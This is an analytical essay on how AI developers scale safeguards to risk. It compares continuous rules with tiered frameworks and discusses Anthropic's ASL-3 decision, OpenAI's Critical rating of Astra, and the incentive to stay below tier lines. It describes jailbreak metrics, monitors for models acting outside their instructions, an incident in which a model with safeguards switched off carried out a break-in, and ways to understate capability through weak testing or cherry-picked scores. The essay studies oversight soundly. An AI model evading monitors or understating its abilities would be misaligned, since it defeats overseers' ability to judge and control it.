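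A fixed target gives a developer no reason to do better than T. The UK nuclear industry's two limits, with the "as low as reasonably practicable" duty between them, address this problem. For an AI model with an R of 16, similar limits might be 1 and 0.01. The developer would have to prevent 93.75% of the harm whatever the cost, and could stop adding safeguards once it prevented 99.94%. Between those points, whether it had to add more would depend on the duty's cost test.

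The requirement therefore changes when safeguards become cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues later made their filters 40 times cheaper to run than the single filter described above. The new version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first generation. Under the nuclear test, a cost reduction that large would require developers to use more filtering, even for a model whose R had not changed. Neither the basic formula nor a fixed tier would require this.

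However, nuclear operators have much better information than AI developers. Campos and colleagues describe how operators combine event trees, which follow the consequences of a fault forwards, with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. Engineers can then estimate a probability for each branch. An AI developer can draw the same kinds of trees, but has few reliable probabilities to assign to the branches.

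### Paired indicators

Neither R nor e is directly observable, so Campos and colleagues propose measurable stand-ins. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of successful jailbreaks per month. The developer uses a risk model to pair the two indicators, so that a given risk score requires a given level of control.

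In their invented example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, must reach the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. Any two of the example's tolerance, risk score and control level determine the third, just as any two of T, R and e do in the formula.

Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer often has to take e as given and limit the model's capabilities instead. If the best available safeguards stop 90% of the harm and T is 1, the developer shouldn't build or release a model with an R above 10.

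As published, these pairs are still steps, because the required control changes only when a model reaches a listed score. A developer could make the rule continuous by pairing every possible risk score with its own control level. That would need a test whose scores still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Cybench no longer does this well, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator in July 2026 because scores had reached about 93%.

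### A "strong argument" for safety

The "strong argument" that Anthropic currently recommends to the industry doesn't involve such numbers. For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

This approach is flexible because the developer can choose whichever safeguards suit the model and replace them when better ones appear. The amount of evidence can also grow with the danger. For sabotage by misaligned AI, Anthropic expects that a fairly simple argument about what the AI can't do may be enough at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need to add evidence from monitoring, restrictions on the AI's access, and tests of whether it tends to deceive people.

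It isn't a continuous rule, though, because it doesn't specify how much e should increase for a given increase in R. Anthropic asks for "a higher standard" against more capable attackers, but doesn't say how much higher. Two developers with the same model could propose safeguards of different strength, and a reviewer might reasonably accept both. The result is also binary, since the reviewer only decides whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks that third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

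### From a hacking test to dollars of harm

The formula is only useful if someone can estimate R. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success.

They began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten types of attack, from phishing to disrupting critical infrastructure. They then estimated how much harm public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add to each type.

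Their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies show the method. They assumed that there would be 50,000 attempts per year without AI and that the model would add 10%, or 5,000. They took the chance of success, 60%, from a test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 tries. At $4 million of damage per success, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion per year.

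Across all ten types, the total was $67.9 billion. The researchers compared this with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. With R at 67.9 and T at 1, e must be at least 1 − 1/67.9, or 98.5%. The comparison is rough because the law's figure is for a single incident, while their total adds up many small crimes over a year.

They also estimated how the harm would change with the form of release:

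| Form of release | Added harm per year | Reduction compared with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion | None; the harm doubles |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | 0% |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 42% |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion | 99.5% |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Over 99.9% |

On these figures, filters alone fall far short of the required 98.5%, while vetting users is enough. But the reductions are the researchers' own assumptions, and they present 98.5% as a target for auditors to check. They don't claim that any real system meets it. They assumed that vetting would cut the harm from low-skilled criminals to 0.1% of its level under public access, but the harm from state-level attackers only to 9%, since a government can pose as a legitimate customer.

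A bigger problem is that the requirement hardly depends on the result of the hacking test. By the same method, a model that completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 tries would add $55.9 billion and require an e of 98.2%, while one that never completed it would add $49.9 billion and require 98.0%. Both requirements are almost the same as for Mythos Preview, because about 73% of its total comes from phishing, simple malware and other high-volume crime, for which the researchers assumed the effect of AI. The method shows that public access could cause very large harm, but not yet how much more protection a stronger model needs.

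The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If defenders' use of AI prevented three-quarters of the added high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and e would still have to be 96.7%.

Anterola and colleagues recommended a stepped rule in which companies apply stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack even once, with further steps for more advanced abilities. One reason was that a threshold at any particular success rate, such as 5%, would be harder to defend than one between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding. They found too little evidence to produce a number for biological weapons.

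### What an error in R does to the safeguards

The main objection to continuous scaling is that nobody knows the harm to within even a factor of ten. A developer that estimates the harm at R chooses safeguards that let through a share T/R. If the true harm is k times as large, the residual risk is kR × T/R = kT. A developer that underestimates the harm tenfold therefore allows ten times as much harm as it intended.

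The $500 billion starting figure could plausibly be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and the estimate for Mythos Preview changes in proportion, from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Across that range, the required e rises only from 92.6% to 99.3%, but the share of harm allowed to get through falls tenfold, from 7.4% to 0.74%. If the developer built safeguards for the low estimate and the high one was correct, the residual risk would be $10 billion per year instead of $1 billion.

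Errors in e do similar damage when R is high. If a developer believes its safeguards will stop 98.5% of the harm but they stop only 97%, the remaining risk is twice what the developer intended.

Other parts of the estimate are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues used a 60% chance of success for attacks on company networks, based on the simulation. They also multiplied together estimates for each stage of such an attack and got 8.4%, about a seventh as much, but did not resolve the difference.

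A developer can respond by planning for the high end of the range. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how a cautious assessor uses the upper confidence bound on the probability of harm, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary requirements uses the lower bound. For Mythos Preview, on the starting figure alone, the two bounds give 99.3% and 92.6%. The formula doesn't determine which bound to use. The upper bound is safer but would probably mean turning away many more honest users.

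Defenders of continuous scaling can reply that tiers depend on the same uncertain estimates, but leave them unstated. A company that assigns one set of safeguards to a whole tier assumes they are strong enough for the most dangerous model in it. If that model has an R of 40 and the safeguards stop 90% of the harm, the company has accepted a residual risk of 4, even if it never calculated that figure.

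Companies seldom state such a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found that threshold definitions were largely qualitative. Capability thresholds can also miss changes in the outside world. If twice as many criminals start to use AI, R may double while the model's capabilities, and so its tier, stay the same.

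Tiers don't remove the uncertainty, but they limit how often a developer has to face it, because the developer can make one careful estimate per threshold and add a generous margin. Under a continuous rule, fine distinctions between models may be mostly noise.

These errors matter less if they affect every model equally. If the worldwide cost of cybercrime is twice the estimate, R doubles for every model, and a model estimated to be twice as dangerous as another is still twice as dangerous. The developer would know to let through half as large a share of the more dangerous model's potential harm, even without knowing the right share for either model. Errors specific to one model, such as a test that missed an ability, would make the comparison wrong.

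## What happens at the boundary between two tiers?

When a tier boundary falls between two similar models, the developer has to give them very different safeguards. This cliff effect leaves the model just below the boundary with too little protection and gives the one just above it more than it needs.

Suppose a developer draws a line at R = 8, where R is the expected harm per year without safeguards. Its safeguards stop 50% of the harm from models below the line and 93.75% of the harm from models above it. A model at 7.9 leaves a residual risk of 7.9 × 0.5 = 3.95, while a model at 8.1 leaves 8.1 × 0.0625 = 0.51. The second model is slightly more dangerous without safeguards, but its residual risk is about an eighth as large. A model in the upper tier would need an R of about 63 to have the same residual risk as the model at 7.9.

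If the developer will tolerate a residual risk of 1, its safeguards compare with what each model needs as follows:

| R | Share the tier's safeguards stop | Share they need to stop | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 2.50 |
| 7.9 | 50% | 87.3% | 3.95 |
| 8.1 | 93.75% | 87.7% | 0.51 |
| 12 | 93.75% | 91.7% | 0.75 |
| 16 | 93.75% | 93.75% | 1.00 |

Every model between 2 and 8 has too little protection, and every model between 8 and 16 has more than it needs. To protect the model at 7.9 adequately, the developer would have to cut the share of harm that gets through from 50% to 12.7%, which is about two halvings. The developer could let 12.3% through for the model at 8.1, but the safeguards allow only 6.25%, about one halving more than necessary. This extra protection uses computing power and turns away honest users.

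Moving the line reduces one fault but increases the other. With the line at 2, no model below 16 has too little protection, but a model at 2.1 gets safeguards that stop 93.75% of the harm when 52% would be enough. With the line at 16, no model above 2 has too much protection, but a model at 15.9 has a residual risk of almost 8. Reducing both faults requires a smaller gap between the two sets of safeguards.

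### Test error near the line

So far we have assumed that the developer knows R exactly. In practice the developer has only a test result, which may put a model on the wrong side of the line. Suppose the test's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. A model at 9, one unit above the line, will score below 8 about 16% of the time. The figure is about 2% for a model at 10 and 46% for a model at 8.1.

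These mistakes add a lot of risk because the safeguards change so much at the line. The residual risk is 0.56 if the developer classifies the model at 9 correctly and 4.5 if it does not. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is about 1.19, which is above the tolerance even though the correct safeguards would have kept the risk well below it. The mistakes account for 60% of that average.

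The same error does much less damage under continuous scaling. If a developer scores the model at 8 when its true level is 9, it will choose safeguards that let through 12.5% of the harm, for a residual risk of 1.125. Tiers do better away from a boundary, so most test errors are harmless under tiers and only a few are serious. For example, a model at 13 that scores 12 gets the same safeguards it would have got with a perfect test, while a continuous rule would give it slightly too few.

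More testing helps, but the number of tests needed rises quickly as a model approaches the line. Averaging n independent tests divides the standard deviation by √n. If a single test has a standard deviation of one unit, placing the average two standard deviations from the line takes 4 tests for a model one unit away, 16 for a model half a unit away and 400 for a model a tenth of a unit away. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If every test misses the same ability, or the model hides it each time, repeating the tests will make the developer more confident without correcting the error.

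### Claude Opus 4 and the move to ASL-3

Anthropic ran into this difficulty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that as models approach the company's thresholds, "it takes longer to determine their status".

Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which relied on training a model to refuse dangerous requests and on defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, was far enough below the CBRN weapons threshold to stay at ASL-2. But it had improved on some tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a later model to approach the threshold soon. The company decided to use ASL-3 for its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need, because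 it wanted the safeguards ready before they were necessary and expected to need practice at improving them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks. Some outside experts who tested it also said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic described the decision as precautionary, although its policy seems to have left it little choice. According to the company's summary of the rules at the time, a model needed the higher standard if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. To use the lower tier, the company therefore had to show that a model was safe enough for it.

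Anthropic released two models of the same generation under different tiers, Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had measured a substantial gap between them, so the split was less arbitrary than the treatment of the models at 7.9 and 8.1. Opus 4 was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and used tools better. Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

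The main change for users of Opus 4 was the addition of real-time filters on their messages and the model's answers. At launch, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop the model from helping someone through a long series of steps, and was less concerned about single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It warned that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and offered organisations it had vetted exemptions from some filters. The first generation of filters flagged so little real traffic that most people probably noticed no difference.

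Anthropic made larger changes that users couldn't see. It protected the model weights with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so copying them through a slow connection would take a thief a long time and give staff a better chance of noticing. The limit was preliminary, and Anthropic planned to tighten it over time, so at least one part of the new tier could become stricter gradually.

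At this boundary, the main change was in protection. Anthropic described the extra computing the filters required as moderate, and in February 2026 it wrote that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 at "reasonable costs". It also seems to have avoided a long delay by preparing in advance. For example, before the launch it had paid outside researchers to attack the new filters on Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic was still strengthening them, and it had become harder to tell whether its models were above the threshold.

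### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic named this problem the "zone of ambiguity". Its models had passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer.

A company can spend a long time in such a zone. In the worked example, a company that wants a result two standard deviations clear of the line cannot assign a tier to any model that scores between 6 and 10. If its models improve by one unit per release, it would stay in that range for about four releases. If the test's standard deviation were two units instead of one, the range would be twice as wide.

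To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work instead of answering questions. It called the results ambiguous and did not name the trial, which may be the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, partly funded that trial, and the researchers thank Anthropic staff, among others, for help with the design.

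Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, had ordinary internet access. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without their safety filters.

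The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

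The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would have reduced a novice's chances, and at the high end it would have more than doubled them. Anthropic's threshold is for models that "significantly assist" people with basic training, and the range includes both effects that would meet any sensible reading of that phrase and effects that would not.

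The range is wide partly because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The results may also understate how much AI could help a more skilled user, since 40% of the group with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

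On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even outperformed experts on some biosecurity-relevant tasks. The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do is different from being able to do it at a laboratory bench. But a company choosing a tier must decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, which its threshold does not specify.

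The wet-lab trial was also too slow to guide the decision about Opus 4. Its results came out in February 2026, nine months after the model's release, when Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models had launched while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The author proposed running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, and tightening a model's safeguards afterwards if necessary. This could work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

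The same author argued that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 supports this advice. If it had waited for the trial, it would have operated the model under ASL-2 for nine months and then received an inconclusive result.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar decision about its Astra model in August 2026, but with more at stake for its own research. A Critical rating calls for safeguards during development, so it affects the company's staff long before it affects customers.

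On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The new controls included isolated test environments, limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights.

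OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, which required about 20% extra computing power. If the monitoring detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

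Some of the disruption had a different cause. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It also held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it raised its security and safety requirements, and it restarted a large run on 28 August. The company said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much of this came from responding to the break-in and how much from responding to the threshold.

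The Hugging Face incident is also a real example of a model below a tier boundary having too little protection. OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so the model behind the break-in did not have that rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company had switched off its production safeguards as part of the test, and OpenAI believes they would have prevented the break-in. A model can evidently do serious damage during development before it reaches Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires development safeguards for every model.

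### The designation and release of Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding that Astra was Critical. The evidence was strong but not entirely one-sided. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

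Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One way a model can meet OpenAI's threshold is to produce attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Deciding how many systems count as "many", and how hardened they must be, still takes judgement.

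OpenAI released Astra two days later, four weeks after the first announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI planned a delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*), but the original date was unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

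OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the version for Daybreak customers could help with common defensive tasks but would not develop exploits (working methods of attacking a flaw). OpenAI planned to offer more later to defenders whose identity it had verified, through a setting called Daybreak Blue.

The system card shows how much difference these limits make. The tests include writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous:

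| Task | Sol, default | Astra, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

The two forms of access differ greatly, but Sol and Astra differ very little. Sol was below the Critical threshold, yet OpenAI already blocked most of this work for its ordinary users, so crossing the threshold hardly changed what the public could do on these tasks. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, so protection had been rising within the High tier.

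OpenAI's monitoring of the model changed more. For Astra's public release, OpenAI added monitoring, whenever the model used tools, for signs that it was acting outside its instructions. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that this came "with significant compute cost". If the monitor stops a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API ends. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

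Cost and delay were much more prominent at this boundary than they had been for Opus 4. OpenAI had to interrupt research, rebuild parts of its systems and pay for extensive monitoring. Anthropic had chosen its safeguards before it needed them, while OpenAI's framework had no detailed list of safeguards for Critical models when it was published in 2025. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Critical is a higher level of danger than the one Anthropic faced, and OpenAI was also responding to a real break-in.

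### Whether "cannot rule out" softens the cliff

Both companies acted before they knew that a model had crossed a threshold. In the worked example, this is like applying the stronger safeguards to any model that scores 6 or more, which is two standard deviations below the line. A model at 9 would then miss the safeguards only if its score was more than three units too low, which happens about 0.1% of the time instead of 16%.

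The cliff moves from a score of 8 to a score of 6. A model that scores 5.9 gets safeguards that stop 50% of the harm, and one that scores 6.1 gets safeguards that stop 93.75%, the same jump as before. If the scores are accurate, the model just below the new line leaves a residual risk of 2.95, down from 3.95 but still almost three times the tolerance. More models also get protection they may not need. For example, the chance that a model at 7 receives the stronger safeguards rises from 16% to 84%.

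The position of this new line depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. If the standard deviation doubled to two units, the developer would have to act from a score of 4. A company with poor tests would therefore need to apply strong safeguards earlier than one with good tests, even if their models were equally dangerous.

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced their safeguards in ways that made the change more gradual for the people affected. Anthropic started early and spread the work over the months before the launch. OpenAI let research resume one workload at a time and opened access to Astra in stages. These steps did not narrow the gap in protection between a model just below the threshold and one just above it.

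Acting on "cannot rule out" is easiest to justify when the stronger safeguards impose little burden. For Opus 4, a false alarm would have meant some extra computing and a few blocked biology questions, while a missed danger could have helped someone build a weapon. The same caution is much more burdensome at higher tiers, where the safeguards may not exist. Anthropic pointed to the top level of RAND's security scale, which is intended to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND describes as "currently not possible". If a tier required that level of security, a company that could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold would have to stop. It would also struggle to persuade its competitors to stop because, as Anthropic found, a company's own uncertainty makes a weak public case that the danger is real.

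## Do tiers give developers a reason to stay just below a line?

When a tier boundary makes stronger safeguards compulsory all at once, a developer whose model is slightly above the line can save a lot of money by getting it below, or by making it appear to be. Governments have long drawn similar lines in tax and business law, and economists have measured how people behave near them.

### Notches and kinks

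Economists call a line a notch if crossing it makes the total cost jump, and a kink if crossing it changes only the cost of each further unit.

Suppose each extra point of capability is worth $10 million to a developer after development costs, and crossing a line requires a fixed $50 million in new safeguards. Compared with stopping at the line, finishing three points above it would lose the developer $20 million, while finishing eight points above it would gain $30 million. The break-even point is five points above the line, so developers that would otherwise have finished below that point stop at the line instead. This leaves a gap just above the line and unusually many models at it, a pattern economists call bunching.

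Now suppose there is no fixed cost, and the developer instead pays $6 million for each point above the line. Each further point still brings in $4 million after the charge, so no developer stops at the line. A charge of more than $10 million a point would stop every developer there. In reality the value of a point varies, and a developer that gained only $5 million from the next point would stop at the kink rather than pay $6 million. Kinks can therefore cause some bunching, but usually much less than notches do.

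The gradual charge has a different weakness, which is that every point a developer hides now saves money. The table compares what a developer saves by reporting that its model is exactly at the line:

| True position above the line | Saving at the notch | Saving under the gradual charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $50 million | $6 million |
| 3 points | $50 million | $18 million |
| 10 points | $50 million | $60 million |

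With the notch, a developer one point above the line can save $50 million by understating its score by one point, while a developer ten points above has to understate by all ten to save anything. Developers just above the line are therefore the most tempted to understate, and they can also most believably blame a test error. The gradual charge gives every developer above the line, however far, a small reason to understate its score.

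A notch affects more developers as the cost of crossing rises. If crossing the line meant a pause in development that cost $1 billion, a developer would have to finish more than 100 points above it to make crossing worthwhile.

### Four ways to stay below a line

A developer can stay below a line by building a less dangerous model, testing its model less thoroughly, declaring a borderline model below the line, or moving the line. Only the first of these lowers the risk the model would pose without safeguards.

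Staying below a line can be what the policy is meant to encourage. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the training data and the model keeps its useful abilities, there is less harm to prevent, and the developer avoids paying for unnecessary safeguards.

Letting developers stay just below a line works only if the lower tier's safeguards are strong enough for a model there. In the earlier example, with the line at 8, safeguards stop 50% of the harm below the line and 93.75% above it. If a developer brings a model down from 9 to 7.9, the model itself becomes less dangerous, but the residual risk rises from 0.56 to 3.95 because the model no longer gets the stronger safeguards. With the line at 2, where the weaker safeguards are just adequate, a developer could stop below it without exceeding the tolerance.

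Testing a model less hard hides the danger without reducing it. Testers with less time or weaker tools tend to draw out fewer of its abilities, so it scores lower. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Anthropic admitted in a review of its first year that staff had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and there is no sign that they did so to get a lower result. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how a developer may also miss a danger by considering too few kinds of threat, or by testing each model alone when people could combine several.

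A developer can also repeat a test and keep the result it likes. In the earlier example, a model at 9 had a 16% chance of scoring below the line at 8 on a single test. If the developer runs three independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance that it reports a score below 8 rises to 40%.

A company can declare a borderline model below the line without saying anything false. Many thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", and two honest experts can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model has crossed. If they do, the burden of stricter safeguards gives the company a reason to prefer the opinion that it hasn't.

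A company could move the line by changing the definition of the threshold. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that a company might argue for a higher number of deaths in the definition of a catastrophe so that its system would fall into a lower class. But a company may also have a good reason to revise a threshold, such as the original being a poor guess. Outsiders will find the two cases hard to tell apart, because in both the company publishes a new definition and a plausible explanation.

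### Carmakers

Some of the clearest evidence that companies change their products in response to notches comes from carmakers. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) studied the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to cars with high fuel consumption. The tax is $4,500 for a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 for one rated at 14.4.

If carmakers ignored the lines between tax levels, about as many models should fall just on one side as just on the other. Among taxed models from 1991 to 2009, Sallee and Slemrod found 150 just on the lower-tax side of a line and 99 just on the higher-tax side. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. They found no such pattern among light trucks or more efficient cars, which do not pay the tax, so an engineering quirk is unlikely to explain the gap.

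The crowding was greater at 22.5 mpg, where the tax disappears. Of the cars within one mpg of that line, 82% were on the untaxed side, compared with the 57% predicted from the rest of the distribution.

Carmakers responded even where a line affected only a printed number. US fuel-economy labels round ratings to whole numbers, so a car at 29.49 mpg gets a 29 and a car at 29.50 gets a 30. Sallee and Slemrod found 1,424 highway ratings within a tenth of a rounding point, of which 791 were on the side that rounds up, compared with 712 expected by chance. For city ratings, the count was 742 out of 1,382, compared with 691 expected. These differences are smaller than those at the tax lines but still too large to attribute to chance. If an AI company's customers or investors care which tier a model is in, the label alone could cause some bunching.

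A surprise change in Canadian policy gives better evidence of cause and effect. In March 2007 Canada introduced stepped taxes and rebates for new cars, based on fuel economy. It was too late for carmakers to change that year's models. Sallee and Slemrod looked at cars that had been close to a better bracket and whose fuel economy changed for 2008. Of these, 26 ended up just inside the better bracket and 3 just short of it.

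According to Sallee and Slemrod, carmakers can make such small improvements late in a car's development by using lighter parts, reprogramming the engine, or adding a spoiler. These changes save fuel, which is the policy's purpose, but carmakers concentrate them on cars just short of a line. On average, the tax falls by about $800 for each mpg gained. A carmaker whose car is a tenth of an mpg short of a line saves the whole $800 by gaining that tenth, a rate of $8,000 per mpg. The same improvement saves no tax on a car that is further from the next line.

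The researchers estimated that these late changes left society $10.50 worse off per car, assuming $800 is also the true social cost. A smooth tax would have left it $2.70 better off, because carmakers would have made only the changes worth their cost. In the AI example, a developer one point above the line would spend up to $40 million to remove that point, since it would save $50 million in safeguards and lose $10 million in value. A developer 20 points above the line would spend nothing to remove one point, although the reduction in danger might be just as useful.

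### Taxpayers

Pakistan's income tax allows a direct comparison of notches and kinks. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used all the country's personal tax returns for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Each tax bracket had its own rate, which applied to a person's whole income. At 300,000 rupees the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, so someone who earned one rupee more owed about 7,500 rupees more in tax.

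Kleven and Waseem found that self-employed people bunched just below every line they examined, and the bunching tended to be larger where the rate jumped further. Wage earners also bunched, though less. Employers report wages to the tax authority independently, so the researchers could separate changes in wage earners' work from changes in their reporting. About two-thirds of the wage earners' bunching also appeared in the employers' figures, which suggests that most of it came from real changes in earnings.

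In 2008 the government gave wage earners an alternative schedule that in effect replaced each notch with kinks at higher incomes. Bunching disappeared at the old lines, except possibly at 500,000 rupees, where some people could still avoid filing a return by staying below the line. Kleven and Waseem found at most a little bunching at the new kinks, and it could have been due to chance. This supports the prediction that developers would crowd less under a gradual rule. But the new system was complicated, and about 20% of the people who should have used the new schedule calculated their tax under the old one. Some of them may not have responded to the kinks because they did not understand them.

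Many people did not respond even to the notches. In a range of incomes just above each line, people could work less and take home more by dropping back to the line. Kleven and Waseem estimated that 50% to 80% of the self-employed people in these ranges, and about 90% of the wage earners, stayed there. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake, and so were firms. AI companies employ specialists who know where their thresholds are, so they probably overlook fewer such opportunities than an ordinary taxpayer does. But concern for their reputation and the views of their own staff could make them less willing to stay just below a line.

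### French employers

Bunching can appear in reported figures without being real, as French employers show. A French company with 50 employees must set up a works council (a body that represents staff) and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Company tax returns show a large spike at 49 employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) treated the rules as a real burden on firms and estimated that their cost was equivalent to a 2.3% variable tax on labour.

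In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues checked the tax returns against payroll records. They rebuilt each company's size from the start and end dates of every job, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Most of the companies in the spike had grown past the line and under-reported their size.

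The pattern of errors makes honest mistakes an unlikely explanation. Companies of every size often reported the wrong number of staff, and about half of those below the line reported too few. At 50 employees that share rose to about 70%. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one person, and those with 51 to leave out two.

Under-reporting also helped companies avoid works councils. The share of companies with an active council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49. In a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), the researchers explain that employees and unions relied on the declared figure because only the employer had all the information needed to calculate the legal size of the workforce. In practice, employers faced no penalty for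 putting a false number on the tax form. The paper concludes that the line may have hindered growth less than earlier studies suggested, because those studies assumed that companies obeyed the rules.

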